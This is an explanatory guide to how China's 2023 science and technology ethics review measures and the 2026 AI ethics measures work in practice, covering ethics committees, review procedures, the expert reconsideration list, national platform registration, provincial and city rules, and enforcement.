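# How China's 2023 science and technology ethics review measures are carried out: registration, local rules and enforcement

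## What the 2023 Measures require and who is responsible

The Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial), or the 2023 Measures, are China's general rules on ethics review of research. In an ethics review, a committee weighs a project's possible harm to people, animals or the public against its likely value before the project starts, then approves it, sends it back for changes or refuses it. Chinese health authorities already had such rules for medical research involving people. The 2023 Measures cover science and technology generally, including artificial intelligence (AI), and apply to companies as well as universities, research institutes and hospitals.

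Ten bodies jointly issued the Measures: the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), which is listed first; the ministries of education, of industry and information technology (MIIT), and of agriculture and rural affairs; the National Health Commission; the Chinese academies of sciences, social sciences and engineering; the China Association for Science and Technology; and the science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission. They adopted the text on 7 September 2023, MOST published it on 8 October, and it took effect on 1 December. The Measures are mandatory, although they are labelled "trial". The covering notice, MOST's *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023), instructs central ministries and local departments to carry them out.

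The 2023 measures build on a 2022 policy document from the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet. That document gave the institutions that do the research the main responsibility for ethics review and gave the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) overall oversight, according to the summary in the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*. Xinhua's *China unveils trial guideline on review of sci-tech ethics* (2023) reports that the government wanted to fix problems including unclear responsibilities and a lack of standard procedures.

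In 2026, MIIT and nine other bodies issued trial measures on AI ethics review and services (the 2026 AI Measures), dated 20 March and announced on 3 April. The Chinese Academy of Sciences newsletter *清风物语* (2026) reprints them in full. The 2026 AI Measures adapt the 2023 Measures to AI, and the 2023 Measures still apply to anything the newer rules don't cover, so an AI developer has to read both.

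### Which research needs review

Article 2 of the 2023 Measures covers four kinds of activity. The first is research with human participants, including surveys and observation as well as experiments, and research that uses human biological samples or personal data. The second is research on laboratory animals. The third is much looser and covers work that doesn't directly involve people or animals but may pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. The fourth is any other activity for which a law or state rule requires ethics review.

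That last category includes the rules on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis" (software that generates text, voices or images), according to *Redefining Ethical Boundaries for AI-powered Research*, an English guide by the law firm Zhong Lun. Both sets of rules require service providers to have a system for ethics review. The category also includes the rules on human genetic resources.

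An AI project can therefore fall under the 2023 Measures in several ways, and on a plain reading, using personal data is enough. The 2026 AI Measures instead define their scope by risk. They cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical challenges for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development, as well as anything else that other rules require to be reviewed.

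### Who must set up an ethics committee

Each university, institute, hospital or company is the "responsible organisation" ("unit" in the Chinese texts) for the ethics review of its own work. Under Article 4, an organisation must set up its own ethics committee if it works in a field such as life sciences, medicine or AI *and* its research involves "sensitive areas" of science and technology ethics. Any other organisation that needs ethics review may choose to set one up.

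The 2023 Measures never define "sensitive areas". Lawyers at the firm Han Kun noted the day after publication that this phrase determines whether a company must set up an ethics committee, and they hoped for official guidance (顾, 尤 and colleagues, 2023, *企业或需自设伦理委员会*). They thought the duty applied to companies with substantial review needs in sensitive areas, including developers of new drugs and medical devices. Zhong Lun reads the article more strictly and treats every enterprise in life sciences, medicine or AI as bound, which ignores the condition about sensitive areas. The 2026 AI Measures do not resolve the question, because under Article 9, organisations doing AI work are to set up a committee in line with Article 4 of the 2023 Measures, which contains the undefined phrase. An AI company in doubt still has a practical reason to set one up, because Zhong Lun reports that a working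 committee has become a vital criterion for registering an algorithm with the authorities.

A committee needs at least seven members, including a chair and deputy chairs. Its members must include technical experts in the field, experts in subjects such as ethics and law, people of different genders, and people from outside the organisation. In ethnic autonomous areas, at least one member must know local conditions. Members serve up to five years and can serve again. A committee that reviews AI work must have expertise in the technology, its applications, ethics and law. The organisation supplies staff, office space and money, and must ensure that the committee can work independently of it.

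Besides reviewing projects, the committee trains researchers, receives complaints, and handles registration and annual reports on a national platform. It also decides whether a project is on the list of research that needs a second, outside review.

Article 13 requires researchers or their organisation to commission an outside committee in writing when the organisation's own committee is not up to the task, when it has no committee, or when the researchers have no employing organisation. English readers can easily miss the third case, which covers independent researchers, because CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), the fullest English version, mistranslates it as an organisation with "no personnel". The Chinese phrase means people without an employing organisation, and *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (周, 孙 and 周, 2024) lists the provision for them among the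 rules' new features. For AI projects, the 2026 AI Measures send all three groups to a service centre, a body that reviews AI projects for outsiders under the supervision of a province or ministry.

### An ordinary review, step by step

Researchers first carry out a risk assessment, using a method their committee has written. If the project falls under Article 2, its leader applies to the committee. The application contains the research plan, foreseeable risks and plans for handling them, the team's qualifications and ethics training, funding sources, any conflicts of interest, consent forms, the origin of any data, samples or animals, and a signed commitment to research ethics and integrity. If documents are missing, the committee must name all of them at once.

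Review normally takes place at a meeting of at least five members, who must represent the different categories on the committee. Outside specialists can advise but not vote. The members assess whether the project has scientific and social value, whether its risks are reasonable for its benefits, and whether participants will give proper consent. For projects involving data and algorithms, they also assess data security, fairness, transparency, reliability and controllability.

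The committee can approve the project, approve it with changes, ask to see it again after changes, or refuse it. Any decision needs two-thirds of the members present, or four votes at the minimum attendance of five. The committee generally has 30 calendar days from accepting the application to decide, and may extend this in special circumstances if it states the new deadline. An applicant who disagrees can appeal in writing, but only to the committee that made the decision. The 2026 AI Measures allow three working days to appeal and seven for a new decision if the appeal is well founded.

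After approving a project, the committee checks on it again, generally at least every 12 months, and can suspend or stop it. The project leader must report any change that might alter the risks. Partners in a joint project can arrange to recognise one another's reviews, but a project with foreign partners must pass the review that each partner's country requires.

The Measures allow two faster kinds of review, simplified and emergency. In a simplified review, the chair picks at least two committee members to handle the case. This procedure can be used for a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life or a health check-up, a minor amendment that doesn't affect the balance of risk and benefit, or a follow-up review where nothing major has changed. The case goes to a full meeting if the result is negative, if the reviewers have doubts or disagree, or if a member requests one.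 An emergency review, for events such as a sudden public crisis, generally takes no more than 72 hours and follows the same standards as an ordinary review.

### The reconsideration list

For some research the committee's approval is only preliminary. A panel of outside experts must then look at the case in what the 2023 Measures call expert reconsideration. The list of such research has seven entries:

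1. synthesising new species with a major effect on human life and health, values or the environment;
2. introducing human stem cells into animal embryos or fetuses and growing them into individuals in an animal's womb;
3. basic research that alters the nuclear genetic material, or the laws of inheritance, of human germ cells, fertilised eggs or embryos before implantation;
4. clinical research on invasive brain–computer interfaces for neurological or psychiatric illness;
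5. developing human–machine fusion systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
6. developing algorithm models, applications and systems with the capacity to mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness;
7. developing highly autonomous automated decision systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's official explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), shows that the ministry adopted the last three entries as the list for AI. Entries 6 and 7 apply to AI most directly, and neither has a definition or a numerical threshold.

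Entry 6 concerns influence over the public, and the obvious candidate is a recommendation system that picks the news for a very large audience. The Chinese text joins the two capacities with "and", so on a literal reading a system needs both. CSET's translation uses "or", which would cover more systems. The wording also closely resembles a test in China's internet rules. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) explains that providers of recommendation algorithms with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" have to file the algorithm with the authorities and undergo a security assessment. A company that already files under that test can expect its committee to ask about entry 6.

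Entry 7 covers systems that decide with a high degree of autonomy in settings that carry a risk to safety or health. Driverless car software would plausibly meet both conditions. A program that only suggests a diagnosis to a doctor, who then decides, seems a much less clear case, because it is debatable how much autonomy counts as "high".

The organisation's own committee decides whether a project is on the list, which can be hard to judge. If it decides that a project is not on the list, the procedure doesn't require anyone else to check that decision before work begins. This seems to me inadequate only if committees tend to exclude projects wrongly, but they have a reason to do so, since a project on the list needs weeks of extra review.

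After preliminary approval, the organisation applies to its competent department, which is the provincial department or central ministry that supervises ethics review in its area or sector. Under the 2026 AI Measures, central state-owned enterprises and institutions directly under central bodies apply to their ministry, and all other organisations apply to the provincial department. The department convenes at least five experts, drawn from the research field and from subjects such as ethics and law. Members of the original committee cannot take part.

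The panel has a narrower job than the committee. It checks whether the committee's opinion complies with the law and assesses the risks fully and reasonably, and it can question the committee and the researchers. It answers yes or no by a two-thirds vote of all its members, so an absence in effect counts as a vote against. The department generally replies within 30 days of receiving the application, and the committee then makes its final decision based on the panel's opinion. Follow-up reviews take place at least every six months, twice as often as for ordinary projects, and a major change in risk requires a new review and a new panel.

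In an emergency, the 72-hour limit includes the panel's time. The 2026 AI Measures allow 36 hours for the earlier review, which leaves 36 for the panel.

### When Article 34 removes the second review

A listed project can skip the expert panel if the state already controls the activity through administrative approval or a similar measure, and if that control includes compliance with ethical requirements. A licence that covers only technical safety would not be enough. Exempt projects still need the committee's own review.

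顾 and colleagues expected it to cover clinical trials and some uses of human genetic resources that need official approval, but cautioned that its scope would become clear only in practice. For AI, Article 26 of the 2026 AI Measures extends the idea to registration, filing and approval under the rules on deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms and generative AI, again only if the check covers ethics. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology presents this as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

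The effect on entry 6 could be large, since many systems that can sway public opinion already fall under those filing rules. Timing is a problem, however, because the reconsideration list covers research and development, while the duty to file an algorithm falls on the service provider. Neither set of measures has a rule on whether a developer can rely on a filing it has not yet made, so a careful developer would ask its competent department before skipping the panel.

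### Who supervises whom

The responsible organisation does most of the work. Under Article 41 it has to run its own system of oversight and quality control, train its staff and keep track of listed projects, and it is the first to investigate its own violations. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes self-review by institutions as the core of the system. Self-review keeps reviewers close to the research, but the organisation paying for the committee often wants the project to go ahead.

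The competent departments supervise these organisations under Article 40. They set up the expert panels, coordinate emergency reviews in major public crises, handle major violations and may write more detailed rules for their province or sector. The local competent departments are provincial. Each provincial government decides which of its departments is responsible for a given field, so a hospital and a software company may answer to different departments.

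MOST guides the overall system. It interprets the 2023 Measures, publishes the general reconsideration list and builds the national registration platform. It is supposed to consult the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, an expert body, on important questions of oversight. Article 29 of the 2026 AI Measures leaves overall guidance with MOST but puts MIIT, together with other departments, in charge of AI ethics governance. The two ministries issue the AI reconsideration list jointly with the other departments concerned.

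## Registering committees and listed projects on the national platform

An organisation that sets up an ethics committee or approves a project on the reconsideration list must report this on the national science and technology ethics management information registration platform (the registration platform). Under Article 42 of the 2023 Measures, the platform is meant to help the competent departments supervise ethics review. Articles 43 to 45 set out what organisations must file.

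### What to file and when

Article 43 requires an organisation to register its ethics committee within 30 days of setting it up, along with the committee's membership, charter and working rules. Article 44 requires the organisation to register each listed project within 30 days of ethics approval, including the project's implementation plan and the status of its ethics review and expert reconsideration. The organisation must update the record "in a timely manner" when any of this changes, but the Measures don't specify a number of days.

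Article 45 also requires an annual report on the committee's work in the previous year and another on the progress of the organisation's listed projects, both due before 31 March. The Measures make no exception to the project report for organisations without listed projects, so it's safer for them to file one stating that they have none. AI developers also need to check the registration rules in the 2026 AI Measures.

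CSET's translation of Article 52 shows that the 30-day limits are in calendar days. It is unclear whether "before 31 March" includes 31 March itself, but filing by 30 March avoids the problem.

The Measures, which took effect on 1 December 2023, have no transitional rule for committees that already existed. Many hospitals had set up theirs years earlier, so they could not have met a deadline of 30 days from the founding date. In its notice of 19 January 2024, *关于开展科技伦理管理信息登记的通知*, the Shanghai science and technology commission, acting on word from MOST, announced that the platform was open and instructed universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies to register under Articles 43 to 45. It set no separate date for older committees.

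Even new committees may have had trouble registering on time at first. One set up on 1 December 2023 had to register by 31 December, but the Shanghai notice doesn't give the date the platform opened. News of the platform also spread slowly in places. Fujian's science department, 福建省科学技术厅, posted MOST's notice about ethics registration on its website on 5 March 2024, less than four weeks before the first annual deadline.

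### The platform and its users

The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, which belongs to MOST, wrote the platform's user manual, *用户操作手册* (November 2023). There seems to be no later public edition, so the platform's current screens may differ from those described here.

The platform is part of the national science and technology management information system, MOST's shared online system for managing research. Users log in with their existing account, then open the ethics registration section. An organisation that has never dealt with MOST may need to get an account first, which could take up part of the 30 days it has to register.

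The platform has three modules: one for information about the responsible organisation, one for ethics committees and one for listed projects. The first module goes slightly beyond Articles 43 to 45, which don't mention a separate filing about the organisation. Some of the manual's headings call listed projects "ethically high-risk activities".

The manual has instructions for four types of user:

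- **Competent departments** can search and view the records in all three modules.
- **The organisation's administrator** fills in the organisation's details, creates records for committees and projects, chooses who will complete them, and submits the finished records to MOST.
- **The committee's user** completes the committee's record and adds the review opinions to project records.
- **The research user** completes the record of a listed project.

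MOST has administrators of its own, who receive the submissions, but the manual has no chapter for them.

### Registering a committee

The organisation's administrator enters the committee's name and chooses a user to fill in the rest. That user then adds the members and other details and attaches supporting documents. Once the record passes the platform's error checks, the user submits it to the administrator, who reviews it and sends it to MOST.

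The manual's wording could mislead a new administrator. It describes the committee as successfully registered once the administrator has entered a name and a user and clicked "submit". At that point the record contains none of the information that Article 43 requires and hasn't reached MOST, so an administrator who stops there has probably not met the deadline.

The manual explains how to rename a committee or change its authorised user while the record is still in draft. It doesn't explain how to reopen a record already submitted to MOST, although Article 43 requires organisations to keep records up to date. An organisation that can't work out how to reopen a record can call the technical support line, 010-58882999, which is also the number in the Shanghai notice.

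### Registering a listed project

A project's record passes through more hands:

1. The administrator enters the project's name and authorises a researcher to complete the record.
2. The researcher fills in the details and the implementation plan, attaches the related documents and submits the record to the ethics committee.
3. The committee's user adds the opinions from the ethics review and the expert reconsideration, then submits the record to the administrator. The committee can also send it back to the researcher for changes.
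4. The administrator checks the record and either submits it to MOST or sends it back.

The committee, not the competent department, enters the panel's opinion on the platform. The department could catch a false entry by comparing the record with the reply it sent to the organisation. This seems to me the most useful check the design allows, but it only works for projects the organisation has declared.

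The manual also describes no function for requesting expert reconsideration. The organisation has to apply separately to its competent department, and a project record on the platform doesn't count as an application.

These steps are for organisations that have their own committee. The manual has no instructions for organisations that commission an outside one, or for independent researchers. For joint projects, Article 26 makes the lead organisation responsible for requesting reconsideration, but Article 44 doesn't specify which partner registers the project, so the partners would do well to settle this in their contract.

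### Registration is a record, not an approval

The best evidence that registration is only a record is that an organisation registers a committee after setting it up and a project after approving it. The 2023 Measures don't require a committee or project to be registered before it starts, and they don't give the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) grounds for refusing a filing.

The manual mostly fits this reading. For the organisation's own details, it uses the Chinese term *bei'an*, which means putting something on file with an authority. It doesn't describe any decision by MOST after a submission, or any certificate. However, its introduction lists the "registration and examination" of listed projects among the platform's purposes. That phrase may only refer to the ethics review that the record documents. But the manual doesn't cover MOST's own screens, so officials might still check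 filings and return faulty ones.

Registration is also separate from certification. Article 41 encourages organisations to have their ethics review certified under a scheme that the state is to promote. Registration shows only that a company has filed information about its committee, so it does not prove that the committee is good.

Outsiders can't easily confirm even that much. A competent department can look up a committee by name and see its members and documents. It can also search for projects by name, leader, status or whether they have government funding, and read their implementation plans and review opinions. The manual describes no public search. Implementation plans may contain trade secrets, which is a good reason to keep them confidential, but that reason hardly applies to a list of committees.

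A research partner or investor who wants to check a registration will usually have to ask the organisation for a copy of the record, including its status. Article 3 requires the ethics review system and procedures to be public, so an outsider can reasonably ask for those too.

Ordinary projects don't appear individually on the platform, even for officials. If a university approves a survey that isn't on the reconsideration list, Article 44 doesn't apply, and the evidence of the review stays in the university's files. A project's absence from the platform therefore doesn't show that it wasn't reviewed.

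### A listed AI project through the calendar

Suppose a company is developing software for driverless delivery vans. Its committee decides that the project is on the reconsideration list, and the exemption in Article 34 doesn't apply. If the committee and the competent department each take the usual maximum of 30 days, the dates could look like this:

| Date | Step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The committee accepts the application | None |
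| 31 March | The committee gives preliminary approval | Generally 30 days from acceptance |
| 1 April | The company requests expert reconsideration | None |
| 1 May | The competent department sends the panel's approval | Generally 30 days from receiving the request |
| 4 May | The committee gives final approval | None |
| 3 June | Last day to register the project | 30 days from approval |
| 4 November | Last day for the first follow-up review | Generally six months |
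| Before 31 March next year | The company files its two annual reports | Fixed date |

The company waits 64 days from acceptance to final approval. It could wait longer, because neither 30-day limit is absolute and two of the steps in between have no time limit.

Article 44 doesn't specify whether the 30 days for registration run from the preliminary or the final approval. The final approval makes much more sense, because the filing has to cover the reconsideration. Counting from the preliminary approval on 31 March would put the deadline on 30 April, a day before the panel's answer is due.

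The company can start work on 4 May without waiting to register. To save time, its administrator could create the project record in April, since this requires only a name and an authorised user. The researcher could then fill in the plan while the panel considers the case, and the committee could add the opinions in May.

If the company changes its safety plan because of the November review, it must update the record promptly. The Measures don't specify whether the company files a new record or amends the old one when a major change in risk means the committee and a panel have to review the project again. In either case, it would be prudent to do so within 30 days of the new approval.

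The following March, the company reports on the committee's work in the previous year and on the van project's progress. If the first follow-up review took place on 4 November, the next is generally due by 4 May.

### Where filings can go wrong

The simplest mistake is to register late. In the van example, a researcher who finishes the record on 2 June leaves the committee and the administrator one day to do their parts. An internal deadline two weeks after approval would leave some time for corrections. Article 47, which lists violations by organisations and researchers, doesn't name late registration, but its last item covers any other breach of the Measures.

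Organisations can also confuse the ethics reports with another annual report on the same MOST system. In *关于开展2025年科研诚信和作风学风建设年度报告有关工作的通知* (2025), 福建省科学技术厅 asked organisations to report on research integrity by 31 December 2025. That report covers training, internal rules and the handling of misconduct from January to November. Filing it in December doesn't satisfy Article 45, which requires separate ethics reports by the following March.

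Outdated membership is harder for officials to notice. Suppose a committee has seven members, the legal minimum, and its only lawyer resigns. The committee then has too few members and may also lack the legal expertise it needs. Until someone updates the record, a department that looks it up will still see seven members, including the lawyer. The organisation should replace the lawyer before the committee reviews anything else, and update the record as soon as the membership changes.

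The most serious mistake is to treat a listed project as an ordinary one. If the van company's committee wrongly decided that its software was not "highly autonomous", the company wouldn't request a panel, register the project or include it in the annual report on listed projects. An official searching the platform couldn't tell the company from one with no listed projects. Officials would discover the error only if someone complained or an inspector read the committee's files. Article 47 specifically names carrying out a listed project without the required review and reconsideration as a violation.

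A committee that is unsure whether a project is on the list can ask its competent department before work starts. It should also record its reasons for deciding either way. Article 6 already requires committees to keep their reviews traceable, and for an unlisted project this record may be the only evidence that anyone considered the question.

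## Finding the provincial, ministry and sector rules that apply

Under Article 53 of the 2023 Measures, provinces and central ministries may write their own ethics review rules for their area or sector, and scientific societies may write norms and guides for their fields. Under Article 54, a ministry's special rules on committees or ethics review take precedence over the Measures in its field if they conform to the "spirit" of the Measures. Where the Measures have no rule, other existing rules apply.

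Article 54 gives this precedence only to ministries. A province can add duties and fill in details, but if its rules are looser than the 2023 Measures, an organisation should follow the Measures. No article defines the "spirit" or specifies who judges it. MOST interprets the Measures, so it would presumably decide.

Guides from scientific societies are not binding unless an organisation or authority adopts them. Xinhua's *推动科技向上向善 中国科技伦理学会成立* (2026) reports that a national society for science and technology ethics opened at Fudan University on 27 November. Its tasks include work on norms and standards, so more guides may follow.

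### Where to start looking

Neither the 2023 Measures nor the 2026 AI Measures provide for a public index of local and sector rules, so an organisation has to search for them. Four questions narrow the search:

1. What is the research about? AI work leads to the 2026 AI Measures, and medical research on people leads to the health ministry's rules. Some projects fall under both.
2. Who supervises the organisation? A company usually answers to a provincial department, while an institute directly under a ministry answers to that ministry.
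3. Where is the organisation? The province may have its own rules, and so may the city.
4. Who is paying? A public funder can demand ethics approval earlier than the national rules do.

Local documents look alike, but their force often depends on parts that readers skip, such as the list of addressees and the closing articles. The documents from Chongqing, Shenzhen and Hunan differ in these parts.

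### Chongqing: a guide with reporting duties

The science and technology bureau of Chongqing, a city with the rank of a province, issued an operating guide, *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024), on 23 December 2024. The guide took effect on 1 February 2025 and applies to organisations, researchers and research managers in the city. Most of it repeats the 2023 Measures.

The main addition is a separate category for AI. The guide requires ethics review for AI management, development, supply and use, including policymaking, sales, purchasing and consumption, and sets no risk threshold. Read literally, it would require an ethics review when a Chongqing restaurant buys a booking chatbot, which the bureau is very unlikely to have intended. The 2026 AI Measures, by contrast, cover only research, development and similar work that may pose ethical risks.

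The guide also requires an organisation to send the bureau a form about its committee within 30 days of setting it up, in addition to registering on the national platform. By 31 March each year, the organisation must send another form with the committee's budget and the number of projects reviewed under each procedure. This gives the city a count of ordinary reviews, which the national platform doesn't record individually. Each committee must also keep a ledger of its reviews.

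It is unclear how binding the guide is. The cover notice instructs recipients to comply, but Article 27 describes the guide as only "general guidance" and says that laws, regulations and government rules override it. An organisation would be wise to file the forms, since filing takes little effort and the bureau is its supervisor. Because the AI category is broad, a business that only uses AI can reasonably ask the bureau before convening a committee.

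Under the guide, an organisation without a capable committee "may" commission an outside one as needed. Article 13 of the national 2023 Measures requires it to do so, and that duty still applies.

### Shenzhen: a plan addressed to officials

The general office of Shenzhen's government issued *深圳市关于加强科技伦理治理的实施方案* on 9 November 2024. This implementation plan is addressed to district governments and city departments, so it binds them directly and affects companies mostly through the actions those bodies take.

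The plan sets up a mechanism for coordinating city departments, with its office in the science and technology innovation bureau, and an expert committee to advise on major decisions. It also names a lead department for each field, which is the most useful part for a company. The innovation bureau leads on AI research and city-funded projects, while the industry and information technology bureau leads on the AI industry, so a firm that develops and sells a model may deal with two bureaus. The health commission leads on medical research in hospitals, and the financial regulator leads on financial technology.

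Under the plan, the project leader and the organisation must sign an ethics commitment before the city approves a city-funded project in a sensitive field such as AI or medicine. The city automatically rejects applications for its projects, prizes or honours from anyone who has breached ethics requirements.

The 2023 Measures define the local competent department as a provincial one, but Shenzhen is a city in Guangdong province. The plan assigns city departments to organise expert reconsideration "according to the rules". It does not specify whether Guangdong has delegated this task to them. A Shenzhen company with a listed project should ask the province or the city where to apply.

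### Hunan: no approval, no grant

Five Hunan provincial departments issued *湖南省科技计划项目科技伦理管理工作规范* (2025) on 3 September 2025, effective for five years from 15 October. The rules bind organisations with provincially funded science projects that involve people or animals, or carry other ethical risks. They do not cover privately funded projects in Hunan, but the 2023 Measures still apply to those projects.

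The province enforces these rules through research funding. The funding department generally won't accept an application without approval from the applicant's ethics committee, which normally uses the simplified procedure for this first review. If the project wins funding, the committee reviews it again, at a full meeting where necessary, unless the first approval suffices. The funding department also organises an expert reconsideration of any listed project. If a project fails the second review or the reconsideration, the department cancels the award. No one can sign the funding contract without the ethics approval, and the department checks compliance again at the end.

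A risky project can therefore go through two committee reviews and a panel. For programmes with very many applicants, such as the provincial natural science foundation, the committee can instead issue a simple consent to apply. Applicants can include the cost of review meetings and experts in their budgets.

Every partner in a joint project must carry out a review, but the others can use the simplified procedure once the lead organisation's committee has approved the project. Hunan also runs its own information platform and accepts committee registrations there or on a national sector system, but committees must still be registered on MOST's national platform.

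More local laws are likely. 瞭望's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) describes local AI legislation as a trial run for later national rules. AI companies should look for such regulations as well as bureau guides, because a regulation passed by a local people's congress would carry more legal weight than a bureau's guide.

### The 2026 AI Measures

The ministry rules matter more to an AI developer than any of these local texts. The 2026 AI Measures took effect when they were issued, with no grace period and no rule for projects already under way. The text is dated 20 March, but *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, published by SESEC, a European standards project in China, gives the date of issue as 2 April.

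The application must include more technical detail than an ordinary one. According to the translation by Geopolitechs, it must describe how the algorithm works, where the data come from and how the developer obtained them, how the system will be tested, what products will result and who the expected users are. The risk assessment must include measures for monitoring and early warning.

The reviewers then consider six matters:

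- **Human well-being:** whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
- **Fairness:** whether the choice of training data and the design are reasonable, and what the developer has done to prevent bias and exploitation by algorithm.
- **Control and reliability:** whether the system copes with extreme conditions and interference, and whether users can intervene in its basic operation.
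- **Transparency:** whether the developer discloses the system's purpose, logic and risks, and uses effective means to explain its behaviour.
- **Accountability:** whether logs make each stage traceable, and whether the staff are qualified.
- **Privacy:** whether personal data are safe from collection through to use.

None of these has a numerical test, so two competent committees could disagree about how much bias is acceptable and both be following the rules.

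Geopolitechs translates the middle option among the possible decisions as "approval after modification", but MIIT describes it as "revise and then review again". On MIIT's wording, a developer that makes the requested changes still has to wait for a second decision. Applicants have three working days to appeal from the day they receive the decision, whereas the 2023 Measures set no deadline for appeals.

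### Service centres

Provinces and ministries may set up service centres within existing organisations. A centre needs full-time staff capable of ethics review and can offer reviews, reconsideration, training and advice. The Measures don't oblige any province to create one, so a small company without a committee could be required to use a centre when its province has none. The text doesn't limit centres to local clients, so one elsewhere may be an option, but the company should check with its own department first.

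The provincial or ministry department that convenes a reconsideration can hand the work to a centre, but a centre may not reconsider a project it has already reviewed. If a province's only centre did the first review, the province must find someone else to do the second.

Despite the ban, nothing in the text stops a centre from advising a company on its application and then reviewing that application. A centre that earns money from advice would have a reason to be lenient, so a cautious client would use different bodies for advice and review.

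### Does every AI developer need a committee?

Article 9 of the trial AI ethics rules refers back to Article 4 of the 2023 Measures, which includes a condition about sensitive areas. The text therefore supports a weaker claim than Geopolitechs' introduction to its translation, which states that all universities, research institutions and companies engaged in AI development must establish committees. Digital Watch's *China sets trial ethics rules for AI science and technology activities* also omits the condition.

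Article 12 of the 2026 AI Measures has a procedure for organisations that have no committee. This fits the conditional reading better than the alternative, in which Article 9 is a duty on everyone and Article 4 governs only how to carry it out. CSET's summary of the August 2025 draft, in *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, also describes a choice to "set up or outsource" a committee. Every developer within the scope of the measures still needs a review.

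### The AI list, filing and registration

MIIT and its partners published the AI reconsideration list as an annex to the measures. Its three entries match the last three on the general list. The ministries can change the AI list separately, so developers should check both lists for amendments.

Geopolitechs also claims that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm with the authorities. None of the 37 articles in its translation of the 2026 AI Measures contains that requirement. Under Article 26, a filing that already includes an ethics check can replace expert reconsideration, but not the first review. The authorities that handle filings may well ask about ethics under their own rules, since Zhong Lun reports that they look for a working committee. A company should therefore keep its approval ready.

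Developers register committees and listed projects on the same national platform as under the 2023 Measures, with the same deadlines and annual reports. Service centres must also register and report. MOST shares the information with the other departments. A developer that uses a service centre is still responsible for registering its own listed project.

The measures contain no fines of their own. For violations, Article 32 refers to the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, along with other relevant rules.

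### MIIT's pilot programme

On 9 May 2026 MIIT announced a pilot to implement the measures, starting in provinces that host national pilot zones for AI innovation, as Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports. The provinces are to write more detailed review rules, help organisations set up committees, and test service centres, according to Xinhua's Chinese report. MIIT also plans a national network to monitor ethical risks. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* adds that the pilot should produce more than five standards and a database of risk cases. The standards could give committees the tests that the six criteria lack.

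The pilot was still running on 26 August, when vice-minister Xin Guobin said at a press conference that MIIT was organising AI ethics review and services in several cities, according to *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查与服务实践* (成都商报, 2026). The article does not include the names of the cities or the number of reviews or service centres. A developer looking for a centre will probably have to ask its provincial department.

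### Health and life science rules

Life science and medical research involving people has its own binding ethics review measures, which the National Health Commission and three other bodies issued in February 2023, months before the general Measures. Article 54 of the general Measures lets such sector rules prevail in their field. As a result, some research on existing data or samples is exempt from review under the health measures if it harms nobody and involves no sensitive personal information or commercial interests. Hunan's rules recognise the same exemption. A company developing a product will rarely qualify, because it has a commercial interest.

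MOST's guidelines have less force. *科技部最新发布，规范AI医学影像研究* (刘, 2026) describes the newest one, on AI in medical imaging, which MOST published on 27 August. The medical ethics subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission wrote the guideline, under which researchers should not pass off synthetic scans as real patient data, or use them to exaggerate a model's performance or avoid ethics review. Ethics committees should also keep checking whether a model's performance drifts after it goes into use.

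MOST published guidelines on human genetic data in May 2026, and on brain–computer interfaces and human genome editing in 2024. These guidelines are advisory and don't create penalties. They can still affect a committee's decision, because Article 3 of the 2023 Measures requires researchers to follow ethical norms, and the committee can use a guideline to interpret those norms. A researcher who departs from a guideline should record the reason in the application.

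Suppose a hospital in Hunan wins a provincial grant to develop software that reads CT scans, with a Shenzhen company as its partner. The health measures govern the research on patients, and the 2026 AI Measures govern the software. Hunan's funding rules require ethics approval before the application, and a review by each partner. The Shenzhen plan names the city bureau the company can ask for help. Both committees can use the imaging guideline as a checklist, but it doesn't replace any required review.

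## Checking compliance and punishing violations

Article 46 of the 2023 Measures allows anyone to report a suspected breach of research ethics, either to the organisation doing the research or to its competent department. The Measures set no deadline for a reply and don't protect complainants from retaliation, so an employee who distrusts the organisation would do better to go straight to the department.

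### Which acts count

Article 47 applies to organisations and researchers. Besides its catch-all for other breaches, it names five acts, in CSET's translation:

- obtaining approval by fraud, or forging or altering review documents;
- carrying out a project on the reconsideration list without the required review and expert reconsideration;
- carrying out any other project without the approval it needs;
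- going beyond what the committee approved;
- interfering with a review or obstructing it.

Article 48 makes ethics review committees and their members liable if they falsify materials to help a project get approved, show favouritism, abuse their power or neglect their duties.

An investigator can prove most of these acts from the files, without deciding whether the research was ethical. A committee that holds a proper meeting and then approves a badly biased system is much harder to punish. The violation that fits best is probably "neglect of duty", which the Measures don't define.

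### Who investigates

Under Article 49, the organisation first investigates its own people. If the suspect is the organisation or its head, the case goes to the authority directly above it, such as the ministry that runs an institute. Many private companies have no such authority, so the provincial science department organises the investigation in their cases. Article 50 assigns major cases to the competent departments but does not define "major". For publicly funded projects, Article 51 puts the body that manages the funding in charge, and the organisation must cooperate and discipline whoever was responsible.

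If an engineer at the delivery-van company tests new software on public roads without the committee's approval, the company investigates the engineer. If the chief executive ordered the test, the provincial science department investigates instead. If a city grant paid for the software, the city department that manages the grant organises the investigation.

The last two situations can easily occur together, and the Measures don't specify who takes the lead when they do. MOST's general rules on misconduct allow a joint investigation, after which each department imposes the penalties within its own powers.

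### The penalties are in other laws

The 2023 Measures set no fines of their own. Articles 47 and 48 leave punishment to the "agency with jurisdiction" under other laws and rules, and provide for civil liability if a violation causes damage and criminal liability if it is a crime. The 2026 AI Measures also rely on other laws for punishment.

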